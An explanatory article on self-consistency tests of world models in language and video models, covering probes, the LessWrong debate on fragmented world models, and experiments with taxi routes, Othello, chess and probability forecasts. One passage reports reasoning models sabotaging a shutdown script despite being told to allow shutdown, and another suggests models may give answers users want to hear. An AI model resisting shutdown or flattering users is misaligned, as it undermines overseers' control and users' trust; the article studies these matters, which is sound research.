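# Self-consistency as a test of world models in language and video models

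## What a self-consistency test measures and why models might fail it

A self-consistency test puts related questions to a model and checks whether the answers can all be true together. Suppose a tester asks a language model about three towns in separate conversations and gets the answers that A is north of B, B is north of C, and C is north of A. The tester can tell that no map fits these answers without knowing where the towns are, so the method works even when the truth is unknown, disputed or still in the future. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) test probability forecasts this way. They remark that people who ask a language model how likely an event is may trust that the number comes from a coherent world model.

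The same idea applies to video. If the camera in a generated clip turns away from a red house and the house is blue when the camera turns back, the clip could not have been filmed on an ordinary street.

Language and video models often fail such tests, and researchers disagree about what the failures mean. A model may have no coherent representation of the map or the street, or it may have one that its outputs don't reflect.

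### World models and the systems that may contain them

A world model is information inside a learned model about the states of a world and how they change, which the learned model uses to make predictions. The world can be as small as a board game. Definitions differ in what they require. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions, and says it need not reproduce the world in full detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes between researchers who want a representation that captures the structure behind what the model observes and those who judge a world model by how well it simulates how the world changes over time.

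In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only a representation of the current state, with no simulation of actions. But they look for that representation in the network's internals and do not accept good performance as proof. For example, a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

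What a contradiction can show about a model depends partly on how the model produces its output. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the process in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through many layers, in which information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. It then gives a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next in a large body of text gets a higher probability. Post-training then trains the model further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate several answers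 to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Neither stage, in this basic form, checks whether answers from separate conversations agree.

To make a video, a diffusion model starts from random noise in the shape of a whole clip and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt, a starting image or a camera path. It learns to do this in training by predicting the noise that engineers have added to real videos. In the basic design, the model generates all the frames of a clip together. Longer videos are often made by chaining clips, each starting from the last frames of the one before. The system can then keep information about a room that is out of view only in those frames or in some added memory. Video research therefore needs two separate terms. Temporal coherence is smooth agreement between neighbouring frames. World consistency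 means that at least one possible world could have produced the video or set of videos. A temporally coherent clip can still show a room with its door on a different wall when the camera returns.

Researchers use probes to look past a model's output. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity, such as a town's latitude, from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). Information that a probe can read is called decodable, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with interventions, in which they deliberately change the activations and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text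 when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, which showed that it used the sentiment information they had decoded.

### Consistency without truth, and truth without consistency

Self-consistency means agreement among a model's own answers or predictions, whether or not they are true. An unrelated decoding method has the same name. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which samples several answers to one question and keeps the one that wins a majority vote. It is used to get better answers and does not test whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

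Accuracy is agreement with the facts. If the three towns lie in the order A, B, C from north to south, the model with the impossible cycle has two of its three answers right. A model that reverses north and south gets all three wrong but never contradicts itself. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example, an imaginary model that is coherent but useless because it places every country on Earth at the North Pole and gives each an area of exactly one square metre.

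Their inconsistency score is the share of a model's asserted relations that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ordering. If the experimenters supply no facts, any ordering is allowed, and the score measures only contradiction. If they specify the full true ordering, the score is the ordinary error rate.

Calibration is also different from coherence. A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose a place gets rain on half of all days. For questions about rain, a model uses only the long-run record and gives 50% every day. For questions about dry weather, it uses the barometer and gives 80% on half the days and 20% on the rest, and dry days occur at those rates. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but when the barometer is high, the model's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 130%. A model that always gave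 90% for rain and 10% for dry weather would be coherent but badly calibrated.

A good world model does not guarantee true statements either. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out that a model with an excellent world model could still make overconfident claims from partial information, while a model with a poor one could avoid false claims by abstaining when uncertain.

### Fragments or bad incentives

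The two main explanations for self-contradiction were debated on the forum LessWrong under David Manheim's *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* (2023). Manheim thinks that language models contain many models of the world, learned from many kinds of text, and switch between them as an improvising actor switches characters. People also switch between partial models. A biologist thinking about a hormone, for example, does not start from quantum physics. But part of a person's coherent picture of the world is knowing which partial model applies when, and that fiction is fiction. Manheim doubts that language models have this knowledge. His example is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books. He suspects that a model that answers it has no clear boundary between its models of fantasy and its models of reality.

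A commenter disputed this reading of the example. GPT-3.5's answer was set in the Harry Potter universe and included a caveat that it lacked information about the ball's magical properties, as a playing-along physicist's answer might. The commenter also asked how a system without a coherent world model could be so hard to push into overt racism, and whether it had a model of racism and of following instructions but none of reality. The commenter thought failures of RLHF better explained false answers, because training rewards a model for attempting an answer but not for admitting ignorance, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that isn't factual.

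Manheim answered that he was "not saying there is no world model", but that he saw "a bunch of fragments". On racism, he thought there was little to explain, because fine-tuning can in effect impose enormous penalties on particular words and phrases without any coherent picture behind them. He agreed that part of the problem is that the model produces one token at a time and cannot take back a claim it has begun. He attributed this to the way the network is used, not to the distribution of text implicit in it. This is a third explanation, which faults neither the stored knowledge nor the reward.

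A model that contradicts itself may have a representation failure or an alignment failure. In a representation failure, the model holds no single coherent state from which its answers could follow. In an alignment failure, the model holds the needed information, but its training, or the path from its internal state to its output, does not make the output reflect it. One source of alignment failure is what post-training rewards, which is the commenter's point. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Levinstein similarly wonders whether ChatGPT gives an answer because it takes it to be true or because the user seems to want to hear it. The output can also fail to reflect the internal state when training has not rewarded the wrong thing. Other papers use "alignment" in senses not meant here. Lin and colleagues use "reality-alignment" to mean accuracy.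 Papers on video models use "representation alignment" to mean training a generator so that its internal features resemble those of another model, for which "feature matching" is a safer name.

The commenter's account can't fully explain false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, argues that the statistical objective of pre-training would lead a model to generate errors even if its training text contained none, so some errors arise before human raters are involved. However, that result doesn't specifically address contradictions.

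Both accounts can be true at once, as the town example shows. Suppose a model has no idea where the towns are, but post-training has taught it always to answer. It guesses all three comparisons at random. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such models would contradict themselves. Not knowing where the towns are is a representation failure, but the contradiction appears only because post-training discouraged the model from saying "I don't know", which would have been consistent every time.

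Other cases seem to involve a fault in the path from state to output. Lin and colleagues asked models to compare the positions of twenty US cities. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, scored 82.2% inconsistency on east–west comparisons and 25.5% on north–south ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that many models have trouble with negative longitudes, such as comparing −82° with −91°. If so, a model may well have stored usable coordinates but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The researchers did not examine the models' internal states to check this.

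Even if Manheim is right, a model may still be coherent in some domains. Li and colleagues define a local world model as one that operates only for a subset of world states, and speculate that a general-purpose system can have nothing more than this. They also cite work on a network trained on Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on brittle heuristics in its predictions. On that view, a model could be coherent within a domain but contradict itself where domains meet, or where it relies on a heuristic instead of its world model.

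### Causes to exclude first

Conflicting answers may simply be due to chance, which has nothing to do with either account. Software usually samples each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and small changes of wording add to the variation. Liang and colleagues give the example of asking how many full stops a string contains, where slightly rewording the question can change the answer significantly. The variation in answers across rewordings of the same question is called rewording noise, and it averages out. Persistent incoherence is the inconsistency that remains after averaging, and only it bears on whether the model has one picture of the world.

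A model may also fail because a question has two reasonable readings. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models were told to work through a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. They often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers then showed that the resistance largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Different runs had apparently interpreted the unclear instructions differently.

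Graham and colleagues add indifference as a separate cause of failure. One earlier study forced models to choose between saving the lives of citizens of different countries and inferred preferences from how often they picked each country. But a model with no preference still had to pick one, and weak associations with the countries' names may have determined its choice. When a later study offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues therefore use only short, clear questions that either carry high stakes or have an obviously desirable answer, and they count two responses as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

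Ambiguity is hard to avoid in video. If a prompt describes only the front of a house, two separate clips can show different backs without contradicting each other. They contradict each other only if something requires the backs to match, such as an earlier view of the back or an instruction that both clips show the same house.

A model can also fail because it has a fixed bias towards one answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a small language model on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, asking whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time. It also answered mostly YES when the question was negated, so it usually endorsed both a claim and its denial. Yet the model had computed information about validity that its answers did not show. A probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones almost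 perfectly, and the model's own output scores for YES and NO could do so somewhat less well. Those scores all fell on the YES side of the threshold, and shifting the threshold by a single constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A total score can hide which of these causes led to the failures. Lin and colleagues asked the model about each pair of cities in both orders. A model that always names the first city as the more easterly would get the worst possible score, 100%, and a model that guesses at random would do only somewhat better.

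### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to tell apart when researchers change the model or the question. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Cause of the contradiction | Rewording the question | Averaging many answers | Probing the activations | Intervening | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation failure | Contradiction stays, or shifts with the context each wording calls up | Stays | No single coherent state turns up | Changing what one answer depends on leaves related answers as they were | Fixes the trained questions, with little spread to others |
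| Alignment failure | Often stays; may vanish in another answer format | Stays | One coherent state turns up behind conflicting answers | Correcting the path to the output repairs many answers together | A little training on how to answer also fixes untrained questions |
| Random variation | Answers scatter | Disappears | A stable state with noisy answers | Shifts the average answer | Not needed |
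| Ambiguous question | Disappears once the wording allows one reading | Leaves a blend of readings | A coherent state under each reading | Related answers move together within a reading | Not needed |
| Fixed bias | Same answer even to the negated question | Stays | Right and wrong cases are easy to tell apart | Shifting one threshold repairs the answers | A one-number correction is often enough |

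Fixed bias is strictly a mild form of alignment failure, since the model has the information but the output doesn't reflect it. It has its own row because its remedy is different. Villuri and colleagues separate three situations in which a model's answers carry no information. If the output scores still rank the right answer above the wrong one, the model is miscalibrated, and a single correction or a few worked examples in the prompt should repair it. "Miscalibrated" here means that the threshold is in the wrong place, not that probabilities fail to match frequencies. If a linear probe finds the verdict but the output scores do not contain it, the model has concealed knowledge, and repairing it requires access to the model's internals. If neither the probe nor the output scores reveal the verdict, no repair will work.

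The predictions are tendencies, and each method has a weakness. A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own, as the Communications of the ACM article warns, and its success would then reveal little about the network under study. A probe may also fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or designed to detect the wrong kind of code. Retraining can create a coherent state that was not there before, and the resulting improvement looks the same as the release of knowledge the model already had. Checking whether the improvement spreads to untrained questions helps to distinguish new knowledge from released knowledge, but only if those questions are really unlike the trained ones.

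### Why passing proves less than failing

If a contradiction remains after checks for noise, ambiguity and indifference, the outputs do not all follow from a single state of the world. For probabilities, this point can be made exact. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compares a model's direct estimate of an event's probability with an estimate assembled from the model's own answers about the event's possible causes. The gap between the two cannot exceed the sum of their errors, so a large gap guarantees that at least one estimate is far from the truth, even if nobody knows the truth. A small gap does not guarantee that either estimate is accurate, since both may share the same error.

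Whether a model's answers contradict each other depends on how one interprets them. A model might seem inconsistent if it calls an event 60% likely and then turns down a bet on it at odds of 2:1. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single hidden number for each case from a model's answers to some prompts, then asked whether it would predict the model's answers to others. For less capable models, they found that seemingly incompatible answers can sometimes reflect the same number expressed on different scales.

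Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than contradiction, because things other than a coherent world model can produce it. A model that refuses every question is consistent. A model that gives every event a 50% chance passes any test that checks only whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, although it would fail a test with three mutually exclusive outcomes. Graham and colleagues count steady refusal as a single position, and they state that a good score on their test does not prove a model coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe that selects for coherence, meant to find the model's internal marker for truth, may instead find a marker for "most Westerners believe this", which obeys nearly the same logical rules. They therefore also require that the representation be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, that it work the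 same way across subjects, and that the model use it in deciding what to output.

Passing also means more when the test covers more towns. Random answers about which of two towns is farther north give a consistent ordering of three towns three times out of four, so passing that test means almost nothing. Twenty towns make 190 pairs, and the chance that random answers are consistent is below one in 10^38, which rules out luck. A model could still pass in two ways, by storing 190 separate answers or by storing twenty latitudes and working the answers out. An experimenter can distinguish the two by moving one town. If the model computes from stored latitudes, changing that town's latitude changes every one of its nineteen comparisons that the move affects, whereas in a lookup table each of those answers would have to be corrected separately.

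## Tests in small worlds whose rules are fully known

Researchers can learn more by testing a language model in a small world with fixed rules, such as a board game or a street grid, than by asking it about towns. When they ask about towns, they see only the answers and have to guess what state, if any, those answers come from. In a small world, they know every possible state and every move it allows, so they can choose two sequences of moves that end in the same state and check whether a model treats them alike. They also control the training. In most of these experiments, the models were trained only on sequences of moves, and no human rater judged their output.

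### A world of states and moves

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states, a finite list of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and move. An illegal move leads to a reject state that no later move can leave. For a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination, and a move is a turn.

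A sequence model trained on legal sequences gives a probability to each possible next move. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, it has recovered the world if, after every legal history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. They prove that this happens if and only if the model correctly identifies which single moves are legal after every history. Earlier studies of chess and Othello models counted how often the model's most probable next move was legal, and this result seems to justify that simple test.

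The proof only covers perfect prediction, however, and a model with no state at all can score nearly perfectly. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A move is legal as long as its column has room. Suppose a model ignores the history and gives each column a probability of one in seven. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and no column is full in about 99.3% of the possible states. In those states, any move the model predicts is legal, although the model contains no information about the grid.

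### The boundary between two states

The remedy is to look further ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, implies that any two different states of a minimal automaton can be distinguished by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues describe two Connect-4 positions that allow the same next moves. No sequence shorter than four moves can distinguish them, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves also fail to do so.

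The Myhill–Nerode boundary between two states contains every sequence of moves that is legal from the first state but not from the second, and that would be legal from both states without its last move. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%. The model's boundary between two histories contains every continuation that it accepts after the first history but not after the second, and that it would accept after both without the last move.

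Write B(world) and B(model) for the two boundaries. Write D(world) for all continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, and D(model) for all those that the model accepts after the first but not the second. The two scores are:

boundary recall = |B(world) ∩ D(model)| / |B(world)|

boundary precision = |B(model) ∩ D(world)| / |B(model)|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

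In a grid with two columns, A and B, of three slots each, the moves ABB leave two free slots in column A and one in column B. The moves AAB leave one in A and two in B. Both columns are open in both positions, so testing single moves cannot distinguish them. The true boundary between the positions consists of three longer sequences, AA, ABA and BAA, which are legal after ABB but illegal after AAB.

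Another model's predictions are right after AAB, but after ABB they fit a grid with one disc missing from column B. Its boundary contains the three true sequences and also ABBA, BABA and BBAA, each of which puts two discs into a column with room for one. Its recall is 3/3, or 1, and its precision is 3/6, or 0.5. The model that ignores the history accepts the same continuations after AAB and ABB, so its recall is 0.

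The distinction test applies both scores to pairs of histories that end in different states. The compression test uses pairs that end in the same state, such as ABB and BAB. These pairs have no true boundary, so only precision applies. A pair scores 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second. The model with the missing disc fails on ABB and BAB if it counts correctly after BAB, because it then accepts BB after ABB but not after BAB.

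Of the two tests, compression is closer to a test of self-consistency, because it compares the model's predictions with each other. It still depends on the true rules, which determine whether two histories count as equivalent. A model with a coherent city map that is missing one street could place two equivalent histories at different corners, and so fail the test without contradicting itself. A model that ignores the history makes the same predictions every time and passes the compression test perfectly, so the distinction test is needed as well.

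### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment uses a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into sequences that give an origin, a destination and then a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes (computed with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic), and a third from random walks through the city.

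All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they ranked most likely were legal, and 97% of the routes generated by the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time. The table shows the models' results on the new tests, and how often they still produced a valid route when the experimenters replaced some of their turns with random legal ones.

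| Training rides | Location read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model held up far better than the others. It completed 74% of its routes when three turns in four were random, and 51% when the experimenters substituted the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and was trained on about thirty times as many rides, but size alone can't explain the gap, because the noisy-route model was equally large and did badly. Its only weak score was for compression on long continuations, and its compression score on single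 next moves was 100%.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. They collected routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fitted them to one map, using real streets wherever they could and adding a false one only when a route required it. This is close to a pure self-consistency test of whether all the routes could belong to one city. For the random-walk model, the map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. In one version of the map, 1,987 of the 6,400 routes could not be fitted at all. As a control, the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map, at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from these was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that occasional errors in transcribing a correct map could not explain the model's result.

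The compression scores depend heavily on the threshold for acceptance. With a threshold of 1%, a pair of histories fails if the model gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other, even though the predictions are almost identical. The random-walk model's compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.79 with one in 10,000, and 0.99 with one in a million. At the lowest of these thresholds, however, the model accepted so many turns that its distinction recall dropped to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent. That is fair for the two models trained on shortest routes, but harsher for the random-walk model, because its distinction scores at one in 10,000 were 1.00 and 0.97.

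The test is also strict, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the model confuses half of all places. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair and failed the pair if a single turn in any of them fell below the threshold. If the continuations averaged 40 turns, each pair would undergo 1,200 checks. If those checks were independent, a failure rate of one in 1,700 checks would lower the score to about 0.5.

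### A good map and a lost driver

None of the taxi models had any post-training. They learned only to predict the next direction, so nothing rewarded them for pleasing a rater or for answering when they didn't know. The LessWrong commenter who blamed RLHF for false answers may be right about chatbots, but that explanation doesn't apply to these models. Alignment failure in the wider sense is still possible. The probe results are weak evidence for it, since the models may not use the information the probe detects.

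Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk model, looking for a direction in its activations corresponding to each intersection. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For 99.4% of them, the direction alone made the model favour exactly the legal turns. They also tested whether the model had stored how the intersections connect. They inserted the code for one intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%.

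The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to move the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn took the taxi there in at least one tested situation. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

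The model's routes implied an impossible city because its codes for different intersections interfere with one another. It packs thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so the codes overlap. On ordinary rides, the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough to outweigh the interference. When the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal, that signal fades, and another intersection's code can influence the next turn. The model may then choose a turn that doesn't exist at the taxi's true position. Situations this far into a ride and this far from the goal make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map.

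Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the cause by clearing the noise from the position signal. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the right intersection was still the most active, but wrong ones also affected the output. Clearing the noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 90% in those cases. In another quarter, a wrong intersection had become the most active, and clearing the noise cut the probability by 80%.

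They also dispute what the compression test measures. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's activations gave the correct shared intersection after both histories. They then kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still gave the right intersection in 99.8% of cases. This suggests that most failures occur because the model gets lost later in a hard ride, not because it treats one place as two.

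This is good evidence against the simplest reading of the taxi result. The random-walk model has a coherent map but loses track of where it is on that map. That is nearer to alignment failure than to representation failure, but it doesn't fit either label neatly, because the model's record of its current state is itself wrong for a while when a wrong intersection takes over. The close analysis covers only the random-walk model, the best of the three. The two trained on shortest routes broke down after far fewer detours and often failed to distinguish places that were different, so they may well have much worse maps.

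### Othello and the value of bad games

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced two transformers trained only on lists of Othello moves, one from championship games and the other from synthetic games of random legal moves. The next move ranked most likely was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship model and 0.01% for the synthetic one.

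The two models differ much more on the tests of Vafa and colleagues. The synthetic model scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27. When the experimenters replaced one move in ten with a random legal move, the synthetic model still produced valid games 97% of the time, and the championship model 5% of the time. A transformer of this kind can evidently behave as if it had one coherent state, but whether it does depends on its training data.

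Random games are useful because they show the rules without strategy. Strong players never make most of the legal moves open to them, so a model trained on their games has little evidence of whether a missing move is illegal or merely bad. This could explain some of the championship model's errors about legality. It explains the compression score less well, because how bad a move is depends on the board, not the order of moves that led to it.

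The transformer architecture may also play a part. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Training therefore doesn't push it to condense the history into a single summary and update that summary after each move. A collection of separate lookups also meets the training objective if it predicts the next move well enough.

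Despite its good scores, the synthetic model seems to contain something like a patchwork of rules. The 2024 interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* analysed the model's computation and found many rules that each concern a few squares. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers then have to correct it. To find legal moves, the model also relies on individual neurons that respond to particular patterns of discs. Such neurons in three middle layers accurately detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. The report's best guess was that the model's algorithm is just a collection of independent rules, though its evidence did not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

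Commenters on the report questioned whether "heuristics" was the right contrast. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves also runs many local checks, and if a machine ran them all at once, the underlying algorithm would be hard to see. Another commenter noted that the model has only eight layers to work out the effect of up to 60 moves, and that it cannot use the finished board from one move to calculate the next board. A large set of overlapping rules may be close to the best that such a network can do.

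This case is awkward for the dispute between Manheim and his critics, because the network's computation looks very much like "a bunch of fragments" but its behaviour is almost entirely coherent. Fragmented computation does not have to produce contradictory output if there are enough fragments and they correct one another, though some errors may remain. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the synthetic model gives to illegal moves, which stays low through the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58. The paper also trained probes on the model's activations that accurately separated legal from illegal moves.

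### Searching for the worst case in chess

Random tests can miss rare weaknesses, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use an adversary to search for them. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history. To show that a chess model is unsound, the adversary plays White against it, making only legal moves, and wins if the model replies with an illegal one. This avoids the threshold problem because the test checks only the move the model plays. However, it doesn't test whether the model also treats the other legal moves as legal.

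The strongest adversary tries each legal move and picks the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The researchers also used weaker opponents, including one that moved at random and one that used the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues. They trained 24 models on different sets of games and with different objectives, tested each from 1,000 opening positions, and found that none was sound. A model trained on ten million random games lost to the strongest adversary 97% of the time, although models with that much training data chose a legal move in more than 99.7% of ordinary test positions. The detour method did little better than random play against most models, so it is not a very demanding test.

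The most robust models had learned from 16 million games by human players. One of these, trained in the ordinary way to predict the next move, lost only about 38% of games that began with openings from its training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the strongest adversary won 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model looked sound because its moves steer play back towards familiar positions, for which its training data included good replies. Some of the other models became unreliable as soon as a game ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data. A model that worked only from the position should not fail at that point, because the rules of chess stay the same.

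Balogh and Jelasity also trained a probe to read the board from each model's last layer, and used another adversary to make this reading as wrong as possible. This rarely helped to cause illegal moves. When the human-games model did make one under this attack, the move was also illegal on the probe's board 81% of the time, so the activations held enough information to rule it out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probe finds plays little part in choosing the next move, because attacking it had little effect and because the probe and the move predictor depend on almost unrelated directions in the activations. This differs from what Beckmann and colleagues found for taxis, where editing the position changed the route, but Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board in the same way. The model may use another encoding of the board that the probe did not find.

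### Whether a model uses its state on new tasks

A model might predict moves well from a state that it cannot use for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an "inductive-bias probe", which examines a model's predictions rather than its activations. The researchers give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, train a copy of the model to predict the labels from a small number of histories, and look at how the copy labels histories it has not seen. If the model works from states, two histories that lead to the same board should get the same label, and histories that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute one score for each of these two properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

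Transformers trained on Othello did poorly. One scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play Othello therefore gave the transformer no advantage in learning about the board. In a much simpler world, a line with five positions, a trained transformer was better than an untrained one at treating identical positions alike, but worse than every other type of network tested.

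In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force grows with both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was close to Newton's, and in three the force did not depend on distance. The program did find Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

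A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a model could predict orbits perfectly without learning it. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses matter, they again got a formula that made no physical sense. A more serious reservation is that further training on a small set of examples tests what the model can readily reuse, not everything it contains. The scores show that the board and the Newtonian quantities were not the easiest things for the model to build on.

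Vafa and colleagues also suggest that the Othello models relied on the set of legal next moves. The models tended to treat two different boards as alike if they allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained one of the models to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. This grouping is reasonable for a network whose only task is to predict the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. The grouping helps the taxi model because if it mistakes one intersection for a similar one, its next turn is usually still legal.

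### From small worlds to language models

The largest model in these experiments that learned only from moves had 1.5 billion parameters, and the chess and Othello models were far smaller. Each was trained on only one kind of sequence. A general language model has been trained on descriptions of maps, chess rule books and explanations of gravity, so it could in principle have a better internal representation of the state, or several competing ones.

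Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models of the GPT-4 generation on puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person B is two seats away from Person C". The state of the puzzle is the set of seating plans that the clues still allow. When the clues left only one plan, GPT-4 always found it. For the compression test, they wrote two different lists of clues that allowed the same plans, then asked after each list whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 passed for only 21% of states, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed for 53%. No model recognised more than 57% of the statements that should have distinguished one state from another.

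Some of these models had been through post-training, so the argument that rules out the influence of raters in the taxi case does not apply to them. Chance errors are also harder to rule out, because a state counted as failed if the model's two verdicts differed on any one of five statements. If GPT-4 always worked out the right set of seating plans but made an independent slip in 16% of its verdicts, its two verdicts on a given statement would disagree about 27% of the time. It would then pass all five statements for about 21% of states, which is the score it got. That score could therefore reflect either the lack of a stable picture of the seats or careless reasoning from one. Averaging GPT-4's verdicts over many rewordings of each clue list would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment took only one answer to each prompt.

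## Tests of whether a language model's probabilities agree

The seating puzzles could not show whether GPT-4 lacked a stable picture of the seats or reasoned carelessly from one, partly because each verdict was only a yes or no. Probabilities carry more information. A tester can measure how far two of them conflict, ask the questions again in other words, and check how much of the conflict remains after averaging the answers. The laws of probability also let a tester find mistakes on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If a model gives a 40% chance of a recession in 2030 and a 75% chance of no recession, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong because they add up to more than 100%.

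### The laws and a worked example

The simplest law is complementation: the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 1. Under the conjunction rule, two things together cannot be more likely than either of them alone, so "the bank fails and its chief executive resigns" cannot be more likely than "the bank fails". The law of total probability applies when an event X depends on some unknown fact. If exactly one of the possibilities z for that fact is true, then

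P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities.

Suppose a source reports that a factory will close, and the source is either careful or careless. In separate conversations, a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the claim is true if the source is careful, and 0.5 that it is true if the source is careless. These answers imply that the claim is true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. But the model gives 0.65 when asked directly for the probability that the claim is true.

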